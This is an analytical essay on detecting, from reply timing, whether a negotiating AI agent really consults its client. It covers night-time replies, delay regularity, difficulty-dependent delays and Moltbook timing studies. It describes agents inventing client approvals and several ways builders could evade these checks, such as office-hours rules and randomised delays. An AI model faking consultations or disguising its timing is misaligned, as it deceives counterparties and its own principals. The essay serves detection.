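The hour at which an answer arrives can be much stronger evidence than the length of the wait, because people sleep. *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals* (Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki, 2015) reports that calls, texts and emails all became scarce at night, and that emails were also rare at weekends. An agent on a server can work at any hour, so if it invents its client's answers without considering the time of day, some will arrive while the client is presumably asleep.

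Suppose the seller sends offers evenly round the clock and counts how many of the answers arrive between 11 pm and 7 am in the client's time zone. Suppose also that a real client gives 5% of answers in these eight hours. An agent that ignores the clock gives a third of them then, because eight hours are a third of a day. Each night answer is 0.333 ÷ 0.05, or 6.67 times, as probable from the agent as from the client. Each daytime answer is 0.667 ÷ 0.95, or 0.70 times, as probable. If the answers are independent of one another, the seller can multiply these factors. For *k* night answers out of twelve:

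likelihood ratio = 6.67^*k* × 0.70^(12 − *k*)

| Night answers out of 12 | Likelihood ratio for invention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 70 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 116 |
| 5 | about 1,100 |

If an agent invented a client's answers without regard to the time of day, an average of four in twelve would come at night. A real client would average fewer than one. Five night answers would therefore be very strong evidence that no person was answering, and having none would be good evidence that someone was.

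Checking whether an agent replies at night is useful only if the seller sends offers at night. If the seller writes only during the client's working day, an agent that always waits twenty minutes without consulting anyone will also reply only during the working day, so a lack of night-time replies won't show that it consulted the client. The seller could test this by sending an offer at 3 am. A real client would most likely not answer until morning, while an agent with a twenty-minute timer would reply at 3:20.

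The test also depends on the agent not knowing about it. A builder can defeat it with one rule: hold any answer that falls due at night until the morning. If the agent then gives 5% of its answers at night, like a real client, every ratio in the table becomes 1. If it never answers at night, twelve daytime answers in a row become slightly suspicious. Such an agent always produces them, but a real client does so with a probability of only 0.95^12, or 54%, so the ratio is about 1.9.

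In practice the seller won't know which kind of agent it is facing. If half of the agents that invent consultations ignore the clock and the other half copy a client's hours, the ratio for a given record is the average of the two cases. Five night answers still give a ratio of about 550, but no night answers give about 1 to 2, where the table had 1 to 70. A lack of night answers then offers little reassurance, because any agent that keeps office hours can produce it. Night answers are still incriminating, but fewer sellers will see any as more builders add the rule.

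### Clients who really are awake at 3 am

The 5% in this example is a guess, and the ratio is very sensitive to it. If the client gives 15% of answers at night, five night answers out of twelve give a ratio of about 10 instead of 1,100. A share that high is plausible, since activity in the text messages that Jo and colleagues analysed alongside the calls peaked at around 11 pm, when the "night" in the example begins.

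Microsoft (2025) reports, from usage data for its office software, that 29% of active workers are back in their inboxes by 10 pm, and that the average employee sends or receives more than 50 messages outside core business hours. The data exclude customers in the European Union, and Microsoft uses them to help argue for buying AI, but they still show that an answer at 10:30 pm is not unusual. A cautious seller would count only about 1 to 6 am as hours when a person is unlikely to answer, and so would need more answers to learn anything.

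Some people also keep unusual hours. *Social Network Differences of Chronotypes Identified from Mobile Phone Data* (2017) used when people switched on their phone screens to identify night-active "owls" and morning-active "larks". Most screens stayed off at night, but the owls' whole day ran later than average. A client who works night shifts might answer at 3 am and sleep through the early afternoon. If a client is travelling, five answers at 3 am home time may all come from one week in Tokyo. Those five aren't independent, so the seller shouldn't multiply them as if they were.

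Even a small chance of such a schedule weakens the evidence. Suppose that one real client in 50 answers as evenly round the clock as the agent does, because of shifts, travel or insomnia. Five night answers in twelve then give a ratio of about 48. The ratio can't rise above 50 however many night answers the seller collects, because an unusual client would explain them just as well as an invented consultation.

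A seller that doesn't know where the client lives might assume that the quietest eight hours in the record are the client's night, but those hours may be empty by chance. Twelve answers scattered at random round the clock leave some eight-hour stretch empty about 14% of the time, compared with only 0.8% for a stretch the seller has picked in advance. Finding an empty stretch afterwards therefore favours a real client by between four and seven to one, far less than the seventy to one for a stretch picked in advance.

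A company may have several people who can approve a deal. If one is in London, one in Singapore and one in San Francisco, somebody is usually awake, so genuine approvals can arrive at any hour and their timing looks like that of an agent that ignores the time of day. Requiring two approvals also makes the answers slower. Suppose the agent asks both people at once and each independently answers as fast as a Yahoo user, with a 66.6% chance of replying within 2 hours 44 minutes. The chance that both have replied by then is 0.666 × 0.666, or 44%, so the wait will probably be longer.

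The client may also have an assistant who answers the agent's questions. The delays and hours will then look human, because a person is answering, but the seller can't tell from them whether that person is the client or the assistant. If it is the assistant, "My client says no" might be false, or it might be a fair way of putting it if the client has left such decisions to the assistant.

### Hackers who stopped for lunch

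Investigators of cyberattacks have used working hours to find out where attackers are. Aledavood and colleagues describe a case, reported by several news outlets in May 2014, in which Iranian hackers had targeted American officials in an elaborate social media campaign. According to the reports, the campaign was discovered only after an analysis of when the accounts were active over three years. Activity dropped at lunchtime in Tehran, and there was little or none on Thursdays and Fridays, the Iranian weekend.

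The lunch break and the weekend made the activity pattern much better evidence than a quiet night alone would have been. Many countries share roughly the same night, but far fewer also rest on Thursdays and Fridays. The investigators also had three years of activity, while a seller might have a dozen answers. Even so, the investigators could infer only that these people kept Tehran's working week, not who they were or who employed them.

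A group that expects this kind of analysis could try to mislead investigators by working another country's hours. Aledavood and colleagues don't say how anyone ruled that out in the Iranian case. This is hard for people because they would have to eat, sleep and take days off at the wrong times for years, and a few lapses could give them away. An AI agent can keep any country's hours, including lunch breaks, with almost no effort. The method worked on the hackers because their activity reflected their daily routines, which an agent inventing its client's answers doesn't have.

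### From email to a tap on a phone

An agent's question probably reaches the client as a phone notification. The client will probably answer it faster than an email, because the phone alerts them, one tap may be enough, and someone trying to buy a $62,000 machine is presumably waiting to hear about it. The 28-minute median for email replies from phones fits this, though phone replies may be faster than desktop replies partly because of which messages people choose to answer on their phones. The median reply was 20 words long from phones and 60 from desktops.

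Other features of the Yahoo data may make people look quicker than clients would be. Everyone in it had a record of answering the other person, and the data left out emails that never got a reply, whereas a client may swipe a notification away and forget it. The figures are also more than ten years old. A seller who used the 47-minute median for phone approvals could easily be several times too high or too low.

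The general shape of the distribution of response times is more likely to carry over. Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, found a heavy tail even in the number of days Darwin, Einstein and Freud took to answer letters. People who get a notification still have other things to do and need to sleep, so most approvals will probably come quickly and a few very late.

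A client's own habits are a better guide than any average. Kooti and colleagues tried to predict whether a reply would come within 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and 2 hours 44 minutes, or later. Of the 83 factors they used, the most informative was how long the person had typically taken to answer the same correspondent. Using all 83, they predicted the right category 56% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the largest category. Such predictions are useful but far from certain, even with a record of earlier replies.

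People also have their own daily rhythms. Aledavood and colleagues split eight weeks of calls, texts and emails into two halves, and found that people's daily patterns in one half were more like their own patterns in the other half than like other people's. *Daily rhythms in mobile telephone communication* (2015) followed 24 people for 18 months as they finished school and started university or a job. Each person's daily pattern of calls persisted, although many of the people they called had changed.

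Knowing a client's usual reply times can change which approvals look suspicious. Suppose the client is a mechanic who leaves his phone in a locker all day and answers everything between 7 and 9 pm. An approval at 11 am after a twenty-minute wait would look odd to someone who knew his habits, but normal to a seller who relied on the Yahoo figures.

The company that hosts the agent can build such a baseline from its logs. A seller who has dealt only with the agent must rely on its earlier messages. These are a poor baseline if the agent was already inventing answers, because an agent that has always used the same timer to delay its replies will look consistent with its past. If the seller has also dealt with the client directly, perhaps by email when they first discussed the machine, those replies are a better baseline because they show the client's habits without depending on the agent.

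## Delays that are too regular

Suppose the haggling over the machine lasts an afternoon. The seller makes five offers, and each time the buyer's agent says it has to ask its client. It returns after 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 minutes. Any one of these waits would be normal for a person, but people rarely take almost the same time to reply five times in a row. A developer who wanted an agent to appear to consult someone might set a ten-minute timer.

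The seller can measure this evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, as the Moltbook study did for the gaps between posts. These five delays have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of about 0.7 minutes, so their CoV is about 0.07. Because the CoV is relative to the mean, the seller can use it to compare an agent that takes about ten minutes with one that takes about ten hours.

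Entropy measures evenness in another way. The seller sorts the delays into categories, such as under 5 minutes, 5 to 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes, 1 to 5 hours, and longer. If *p* is the share of delays in a category, then

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the categories that contain any delays. Entropy is 0 if every delay falls in the same category, and with five categories it can't exceed 2.32 bits, which it reaches when the delays are spread equally.

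| Delays | CoV | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11, 10, 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4, 9, 35, 120, 600 minutes | 1.65 | 2.32 |
| Nine of 1 second, one of 1 hour | 3.15 | 0.47 |

A client who answers from a phone, sits through a meeting and then goes to bed might produce the second row. The third row comes from a script that sends a burst of messages and then sleeps for an hour. No person could do that, but it has by far the highest CoV of the three. The CoV of *n* delays can't exceed √*n*, so the third row is close to the maximum for ten delays, which is 3.16. A high CoV is therefore not evidence of a human, even though a low one may indicate a timer.

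Entropy gives the script a low score, so using both measures is better than using either alone. But entropy depends on where the seller draws the boundaries. A boundary at exactly 10 minutes would separate the 9 from the other four delays in the first row and raise its entropy to 0.72 bits. Both measures also ignore the order of the delays. Delays of 5, 40, 5 and 40 minutes have a CoV of 0.9, even though the next delay is easy to predict.

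Tests like these are older than language-model agents. In 2008, Gianvecchio and colleagues used entropy to tell bots from people in chat rooms. In 2011, Zhang and Paxson looked for Twitter accounts that tended to post at particular points on the clock, as a program does when it runs at the start of every minute.

Clock times can reveal a schedule even when the delays look irregular. Suppose the seller sends offers at 14:07, 14:52 and 15:31 and gets answers at 14:30, 15:00 and 16:00. The delays are 23, 8 and 29 minutes, with an unremarkable CoV of 0.54, but every answer came exactly on the hour or half-hour. If the answers came at random minutes, the chance of all three doing so would be about 1 in 27,000.

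### The test on Moltbook

The main recent test of this kind is in *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University. It treats regular gaps between an agent's posts as a sign that the agent is following its own schedule, and irregular gaps as a sign that its owner has been prompting it.

The study covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the site's first two weeks. Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each agent's posts. He left out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to others, and gaps of less than a second, because they looked like duplicates. Only 9,838 agents had at least five posts, the minimum for the test.

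| CoV of the gaps between posts | Li's interpretation | Share of agents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The link between waking regularly and posting regularly is weaker than this suggests, because an agent may wake and decide not to post. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts every time it wakes has a CoV of 0. One that posts on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, which Li would call unclear, and one that posts on a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95. An agent with no human involvement would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups for its CoV to fall below 0.5.

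The study's figures also fit poorly with a four-hour cycle. The agents Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour cycle allows only six wake-ups a day. They must have woken more often or posted more than once per wake-up, and bursts of posts separated by long waits would raise the CoV.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no list of agents that people were known to be prompting, and so could not count the test's mistakes directly. In two indirect checks, the CoV had almost no association with promotional or task-related wording in the posts, or with the kind of Twitter account the owner had. Li took this to mean that the signals measure different things, which may be true, but neither check supports the test.

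The support had to come from a shutdown of the site. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, with 1.5 million access tokens exposed. When the site came back online, all the agents' tokens had been reset. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li concluded that the agents under human influence came back first, as one would expect if people had to reconnect them by hand.

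Every agent's token was reset during the shutdown, so a person had to reconnect each one, including those that would then run by themselves for weeks. The order in which agents returned therefore shows how quickly their owners noticed the outage. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more, but that is a guess, and the shutdown doesn't test it.

Another passage of the study gives the opposite account. It reports that 47.9% of agents were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. The percentages could both be right, since one covers six hours and the other about three days, but the explanations contradict each other. The 36.9% is also hard to interpret, because the same study classes 54.8% of all the agents it tested as irregular.

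The reported shutdown times are also inconsistent. Li describes a shutdown of about 44 hours, but gives a start of 17:35 on 31 January and an end of 13:25 on 3 February, which are 67 hours and 50 minutes apart. The introduction at one point dates the shutdown to 1 February, and a start at 17:35 that day would make it roughly 44 hours long. But Li also counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline under either start date.

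The calculation may have created part of the result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap caused by the shutdown. With ten four-hour gaps and the long one, its CoV is 1.58, well into the range that Li calls human-influenced. Even if the agent otherwise posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, its CoV would still be about 1.02. Li describes removing gaps under a second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, agents that posted both before and after the shutdown would look irregular whoever controlled them, and the group that returned just after the restart would include many such agents.

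Li admits that there are no confirmed cases to check the test against. The paper went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and an author's note warns that errors may remain. The version of 12 February 2026 extends an earlier analysis of ten days. The paper's percentages reasonably describe how evenly agents posted, but they don't show how many agents had a person behind them.

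### Irregular timing without people

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) interpret irregular timing in nearly the opposite way in *Form Without Function*, a larger study of the same site. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end. They counted a CoV of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 agents were above that threshold.

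These agents acted far too fast for people. The busiest posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Across all 100 agents, 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the agents were running jobs in batches, with rapid bursts followed by idle periods, like the script in the third row of the first table.

The two studies don't measure quite the same thing. *The Moltbook Illusion* excludes comments and any gap under a second, which would remove many of these bursts. Its threshold for human influence is 1.0. Some of the 99 agents might therefore get a different label under its rules. But a batch job whose messages are two seconds apart would pass the filter and still have a very high CoV.

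Zerhoudi and colleagues also disagree with Li about the default interval between an agent's wake-ups, giving 30 minutes rather than four hours or more. They found that the site's instructions changed six times during their 40 days. An agent that followed those changes would have an uneven record even if its owner never intervened.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, applied Li's threshold to another sample of 10,659 Moltbook agents, matched with their owners' Twitter accounts. They wanted to see whether agents write like their owners. To check that owners weren't writing the posts themselves, they removed the 2,142 agents (20.1% of the sample) with a CoV above 1.0.

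This is much lower than Li's 54.8%, largely because the two percentages have different denominators. Luo and colleagues needed at least three posts to calculate an agent's CoV, and only about 4,200 of their agents had that many. The threshold flagged about 51% of those agents. That is close to Li's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, since both samples come from the site's first two weeks and neither has confirmed cases.

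Luo and colleagues also tried flagging an agent as possibly human-controlled if it showed at least three of four signs: few posts overnight, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven activity from hour to hour, and posting almost only at weekends. This flagged 942 agents, or about 22% of those with enough posts. Another plausible timing test gave 51% for the same agents.

Their comparison of writing does support the CoV a little. When they split the agents at the median CoV, the more irregular half resembled their owners on 32 of 43 writing features and the more regular half on 26, as expected if owners were more involved with the irregular agents. But the difference is modest, and removing the agents with a CoV above 1.0 changed the correlations between agents and owners by only 0.009 on average.

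Luo and colleagues also use entropy to argue that most posting on the site was automatic. They sorted 44,588 posts by hour of the day, leaving out a spike on 31 January, and got an entropy of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. But they pooled all the agents, and the pooled posts could also be spread almost evenly if owners in many time zones each prompted their agents only in the daytime. A seller would have to calculate entropy separately for each client's answers.

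### Rhythms that come from the software

The timing of an agent's actions may be better evidence of the software it runs on than of any person's involvement. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit the same seven pages 30 times each and recorded when each request reached the server. Three of the agents were Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The others were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and all three frameworks ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini.

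Claude's agent was fast and consistent, and Gemini's was slow but even. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds, much longer than the others. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have been waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. Browser Use was quick within a run but changed speed from one run to the next. AutoGen left the longest gaps between its actions on a page, probably because it calls the language model before each one. Kang and colleagues conclude that the timing of requests depends mainly on the agent system's design but may change with the task or website.

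These gaps show that software can be steady or erratic for reasons unrelated to people, though most last only seconds, too short to resemble a client who takes twenty minutes to reply. If the buyer's agent runs on a system that sometimes stalls for ten minutes, its simulated pauses will vary even if the builder set a fixed timer. A builder could also vary the timer on purpose.

Kang and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish between the six agents, 30 human volunteers and three ordinary web crawlers. Using only the timing of complete visits, it was right 85.7% of the time. It did worst on the humans, the category the seller cares about, with an F1 score of 0.54 against at least 0.7 for every kind of software. The F1 score combines how many members of a category the program found with how often it was right when it chose that category, and has a maximum of 1.

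### Clients who answer on a schedule

Some real clients are nearly as regular as a timer. Suppose a client in a workshop checks the phone every hour on the hour and takes two minutes to answer. The seller writes at 10:05, 11:06 and 12:04, and the answers come at 11:02, 12:02 and 13:02. The delays are 57, 56 and 58 minutes, with a CoV of 0.02, although the client read and answered every message.

The seller caused much of this regularity by replying promptly. If it sent its offers at random times, the same client's delays would range from about 2 to 62 minutes, with a CoV of around 0.54. So the seller can tell a fixed delay from a fixed schedule by varying when it sends them.

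| Offer sent | Reply from an agent with a 57-minute timer | Reply from a client who checks hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 11:02 | 11:02 |
| 11:40 | 12:37 | 12:02 |
| 13:15 | 14:12 | 14:02 |

If the seller varies when it sends its messages, a timer will still produce the same delay, while the client's answers will keep arriving at two minutes past the hour. A constant delay is much more suspicious if it persists through this test than if the seller has seen it only while sending messages at a steady pace.

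However, answers that arrive at regular times don't prove that a client is checking messages. An agent may run only once an hour, like the agents on Moltbook, and reply to the seller's offer without asking anyone. Its answers would arrive at the same times as those of a client who checks messages hourly. The builder may have chosen the hourly cycle to save money rather than to imitate a consultation, but the agent's statement that it had asked its client would still be false.

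Approval software can also make real consultations look mechanical. A company running many negotiations might have its system collect the agents' questions and send them to a manager as one list every half-hour, to avoid interrupting the manager for each one. The manager works through the list, and the system returns all the answers at the next half-hour. The seller would see replies at exactly 14:30, 15:00 and 16:00, as in the earlier example, even though a person made each decision.

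The hosting company's logs would settle the matter, but the seller can only ask the agent whether its company handles approvals in batches. Batching would explain the regular delays, though an agent that invents consultations could also claim that its company does this.

### How many delays the seller needs

CoV can't be calculated from a single delay, and two or three delays can look regular by chance. If a real client's delays follow an exponential distribution, their true CoV is 1. The table shows how often a few delays from such a client would still look regular.

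| Number of delays | CoV below 0.5 | CoV below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.01% |

Li's minimum of five posts gives four gaps, so an agent posting at completely random times would have about a 13% chance of falling below 0.5 and counting as autonomous. Short records also miss irregularity that appears later. When Li extended the observation period from ten days to fourteen, the share of agents classed as autonomous fell by 4.7 percentage points. Some agents that had looked regular no longer did, but newly arrived agents accounted for almost all of the drop.

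The threshold of 0.5 is of little use to a seller with only three or four delays, because it takes about ten to bring the error below 2%. Near-constant delays are much more informative. The exponential client would produce five delays as even as the 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 minutes at the start only about once in 30,000 times. Real clients may be steadier than that within one afternoon, but even if a client's delays followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 30% of the mean, five of them would be this even only about 0.6% of the time.

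Most negotiations supply only a few delays. In the business-school exercises that Zhu and colleagues adapted, negotiations lasted at most six rounds, and an agent has no reason to consult its client in every round. A sale like that of the used machine might involve two or three consultations. Kang and colleagues had far more data per visitor, but timing alone still performed poorly throughout the first 30 requests, with an average F1 score of around 0.3 after the first few.

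Collecting more delays is of limited help because some real clients' delays are regular too. Suppose half of the agents that invent consultations use a fixed timer and always produce a CoV below 0.1, and the other half never produce one. Suppose also that some share of real clients answer on a schedule that keeps their CoV below 0.1, and that the rest have exponentially distributed delays. The table gives the likelihood ratio for invention when the seller sees a CoV below 0.1. The shares are made up.

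| Real clients with such a schedule | Three delays | Five delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 3,700 |
| 2% | 18 | 25 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Two more regular delays would turn good evidence of a timer into overwhelming evidence if no real client kept a schedule. But if one client in fifty does, they add very little, because a timer and a scheduled client would both keep producing the same pattern. The seller would learn more by changing the time of its next offer than by waiting for two more answers at the old pace.

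A dealer or marketplace that meets many agents from the same supplier can compare them with one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that four accounts wrote about a third of the comments on Moltbook early in the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Each account might have had its own explanation, but the shared timing suggested to Li that one operator was running all four.

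Suppose agents for forty different buyers all take between 19 and 21 minutes to "ask the client", whatever time of day the offer arrives. One buyer might be that punctual, but forty unconnected buyers would not all be. Shared approval software could still explain the pattern if it held every answer for twenty minutes, and the software's supplier would know whether it does.

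## Whether the delay depends on what was asked

A builder who expects the seller to look for a fixed delay can have the software draw each delay at random from a list of real people's reply times. The delays then have the same average and spread as a person's, and a rule against replying at night keeps them to human hours. But they don't depend on the question. "Would Thursday suit for delivery?" and "Would your client take $60,500 without the warranty?" get delays from the same list, although a client could answer the first in seconds and might struggle with the second.

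The seller could therefore check whether harder questions take longer to answer. How much it learns depends on how strongly difficulty slows people down and whether anything other than a person would produce the same pattern.

### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists often describe a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, a person considering an offer, such as a machine bought with a loan, keeps a running tally. Thinking about the work the machine would do pushes the tally towards "accept", and thinking about the loan pushes it towards "reject". The order of these thoughts is partly random. The person decides when the tally reaches one of two boundaries. The average push per unit of time, called the drift, is large for a clearly good or clearly bad offer and near zero for a close call.

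If the tally starts midway between the boundaries, at a distance *a* from each, and the drift is *v*, then (with the random part scaled to a variance of 1 per unit of time)

probability of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*av*))

average decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. As *v* approaches zero, the average time approaches its maximum, *a*². The table sets *a* to 1 and assumes that a toss-up takes ten minutes.

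| Drift | Chance of accepting | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 min |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 min |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3.3 min |

A clearly bad offer has a negative drift, and the person rejects it as quickly as they would accept a clearly good one.

How hard an offer is to decide on depends on the client's limit. Someone who would pay at most $50,000 can refuse $62,000 at once, while someone who would pay up to $61,500 may have to think. The seller doesn't know the limit, so it can't be sure which offers are hard. Experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing, show the same difficulty. *Fairness, not Emotion, Drives Socioeconomic Decision Making* (Mukhopadhyay, Chatterjee and Das, 2025) reviews earlier work in which some experimenters found that people took longest over low offers and another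 found that they took longest over middling ones.

Whole tasks can also differ in difficulty. Miller and co-authors found in *Strategic risk and response time across games* that people took longer to respond, on average, in the ultimatum game than in a similar game where the other player's behaviour hardly affected their payoff.

### Offers on eBay

The best evidence from real bargaining comes from eBay, where a buyer can offer less than the list price and the seller has 48 hours to accept, reject or make a counteroffer. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analysed about a million of these exchanges from 2012 and 2013, excluding offers that expired and replies that came within ten seconds. The table gives median reply times at the two ends of the range over which each trend held.

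| Response | To a poor offer | To a good offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts | 2 h | 0.8 h |
| Seller rejects | 1.3 h | 1.8 h |
| Buyer rejects a counteroffer | 2.96 h | 5.58 h |

Buyers and sellers were both slower to accept bad offers and to reject good ones, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Cotet and colleagues describe the delay as "hours longer", which fits the buyers' rejections, but the sellers' median times differed by only 30 to 72 minutes.

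Hidden differences between sellers might explain this pattern. For instance, sellers who ask too much may attract low offers and reply slowly. To rule that out, Cotet and colleagues made 3,586 offers on trading cards from 200 sellers, varying the size of the offer at random. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster, by almost the same amount as in the older data. They also rejected higher offers a little more slowly, but with only 644 rejections, the difference could have been chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers included expired offers and assigned those offers the longest possible reply time.

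One can infer little about any one person from these averages. Among 1,127 sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections in the older data, 69% tended to accept better offers faster, but only 53% tended to reject better offers more slowly. About half would have done so by chance if offer size had no effect on rejection times. A seller who expects the buyer's client to follow the average pattern when refusing a price could easily be wrong.

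The evidence is even weaker for counteroffers such as "58 and no more". In the older data, eBay sellers countered good offers faster than poor ones, with the median time falling from 1.46 hours to 0.54 as offers improved. The field experiment showed no clear relation between the quality of an offer and the time taken to counter it, and the direction differed between the two waves.

Very quick answers can also mislead. When sellers rejected offers above 75% of the list price or accepted offers below 25%, they usually did so fast. The model predicts this because a strong drift soon carries the tally toward the right boundary, leaving little time for it to reach the wrong one. A surprising refusal after two minutes may therefore be a client's hasty mistake rather than an agent's invention.

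Some clients hardly deliberate because they have already set a limit. About 38% of the sellers in the eBay data had set thresholds at which the site accepted or rejected offers automatically, which is a form of standing authority. A client who set a limit of $58,000 last week has nothing to weigh when an offer of $62,000 or $59,000 arrives. If the agent asks anyway, the client will answer either one as soon as they see it, and the seller will find no link between the difficulty of the question and the delay.

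### Bargainers who know someone is timing them

If a slow refusal reveals a close call, a client has a reason to disguise it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested whether people do this. Each buyer received a voucher value between 0 and 100, which only that buyer knew, and a price from a seller, which the buyer had 11 seconds to accept or reject. After a rejection, the seller could name one more price, but any deal then was worth a fifth less to both. Buyers therefore sometimes refused a profitable price, hoping for a better one.

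The more a buyer stood to gain from the first price, the longer the buyer took to reject it. On average, a buyer who valued the item at 60 took longer to reject a price of 40 than a buyer who valued it at 50. In an experiment with 66 people, the researchers showed sellers each buyer's rejection time as a number and let them name a new price. Fifty-seven of the 66 tended to ask for more after a slower rejection. They earned an average of 14.1 units, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had bargained without seeing the times.

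In a second experiment, with 90 people, the seller in some rounds saw a message as soon as the buyer decided. During the first half, neither side seemed to use this information. In the second half, buyers answered faster when the seller could see them decide, but their response times still reflected what the voucher was worth to them. People can apparently learn to hide their hesitation, but only partly. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that hurrying is harmful because it leads to mistakes, whereas waiting does little harm unless the other side leaves.

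Paying attention to timing may be fairly common outside the laboratory. In the researchers' online survey of 179 people who bargain, 44% said they pay attention to how long the other side takes.

A client with an agent can hide hesitation completely, because the agent decides when to pass the answer on. In the rounds where Konovalov and Krajbich concealed the buyers' timing, their software revealed every decision at the end of the 11 seconds. A company that hosts negotiating agents could hold every client's answer until twenty minutes after the offer, to stop counterparties from working out the client's limit. The counterparty would then see the same delay for easy and hard questions, even though a person had answered each one.

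### When noticing takes longer than deciding

The buyers in the laboratory saw each price as soon as it appeared. A client whose phone is in a coat pocket doesn't see a question right away, and the time before they look can hide any difference in how long they think.

Barabási compared the size of the emails one user received with the time that user took to reply, and found no correlation. He concluded that a message's priority matters more than its length. Even a strong effect of length on reading time may also be hard to detect, because reading takes up so little of the wait. Reading 300 words takes 75 seconds, less than 3% of the median wait on Yahoo Mail. The finding covers only one person and ignores attachments. Length also isn't a reliable sign of difficulty, since a short email such as "Will you sell at 58?" can be hard to answer.

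Cotet and colleagues faced the same problem when they fitted the drift-diffusion model to eBay sellers. The standard version allows only a fraction of a second for anything other than making the decision, and it predicted far too few long waits. They got a better fit by adding time for sleep, work and not having seen the offer. For many sellers, the fit improved again when they assumed that harder decisions are interrupted more. This probably explains how a difference of seconds in the laboratory can become an hour on eBay. Hardly anyone spends two hours weighing an offer for a baseball card, but a seller who can't decide may put the phone down and come back after dinner.

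### Comparing an easy question with a hard one

The seller sends some questions that any client could settle at once and others that should be difficult, then compares the waits. The seller should mix the two kinds and send them at similar hours, because otherwise a delay caused by a client's lunch break could be mistaken for deliberation. Only replies that the agent attributes to the client should count, since an agent may have standing authority over delivery dates and can honestly answer those questions itself.

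The delays below are made up. Agent A consults its client, and agent B draws its delays at random.

| Question to the client | Kind | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday delivery instead of Wednesday? | Easy | 4 min | 11 min |
| $60,500 without the warranty? | Hard | 13 min | 6 min |
| Company name on the invoice? | Easy | 3 min | 4 min |
| $59,000 if paid in full today? | Hard | 17 min | 15 min |
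| Grey paint or blue? | Easy | 6 min | 13 min |
| An older machine for $54,000? | Hard | 12 min | 8 min |

Agent A takes an average of 4.3 minutes over the easy questions and 14 over the hard ones. Agent B takes 9.3 and 9.7. For agent A, all three hard questions took longer than all three easy ones. Six delays drawn at random can fall into two groups of three in 20 equally likely ways, so an agent whose delays are unrelated to difficulty would produce this perfect split 5% of the time. If real clients produce it half the time, the likelihood ratio for invention is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, which favours a real consultation by ten to one. Agent B's lack of a perfect split has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, which is weak evidence of invention, so under these assumptions the test can support a real consultation more strongly than it can support an invented one.

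The assumption that clients produce a perfect split half the time depends on how quickly they notice questions. Suppose a client takes one minute to decide an easy question and six to decide a hard one, and the time before they notice each question follows an exponential distribution. The seller sends one question of each kind and looks only at which answer took longer. An agent that draws its delays at random takes longer over the hard question half the time.

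| Client's average time to notice | Chance that the hard question takes longer | Ratio for invention if the hard one did | Ratio for invention if the easy one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 99.7% | 0.50 | 148 |
| 5 min | 82% | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 13 min | 66% | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 54% | 0.93 | 1.1 |

With a client who takes 13 minutes to notice a message, as in the earlier breakdown of the twenty-minute wait, the seller would need about 55 pairs of questions before it could expect a ratio of 20 against an agent that draws its delays at random. No sale of a used machine involves that many. With a client who is watching the screen, a single pair could be enough. The seller can try to arrange this by asking when the client will be free and sending both questions then. (The 148 is too high to take literally, because even an attentive client sometimes has to take a phone call.)

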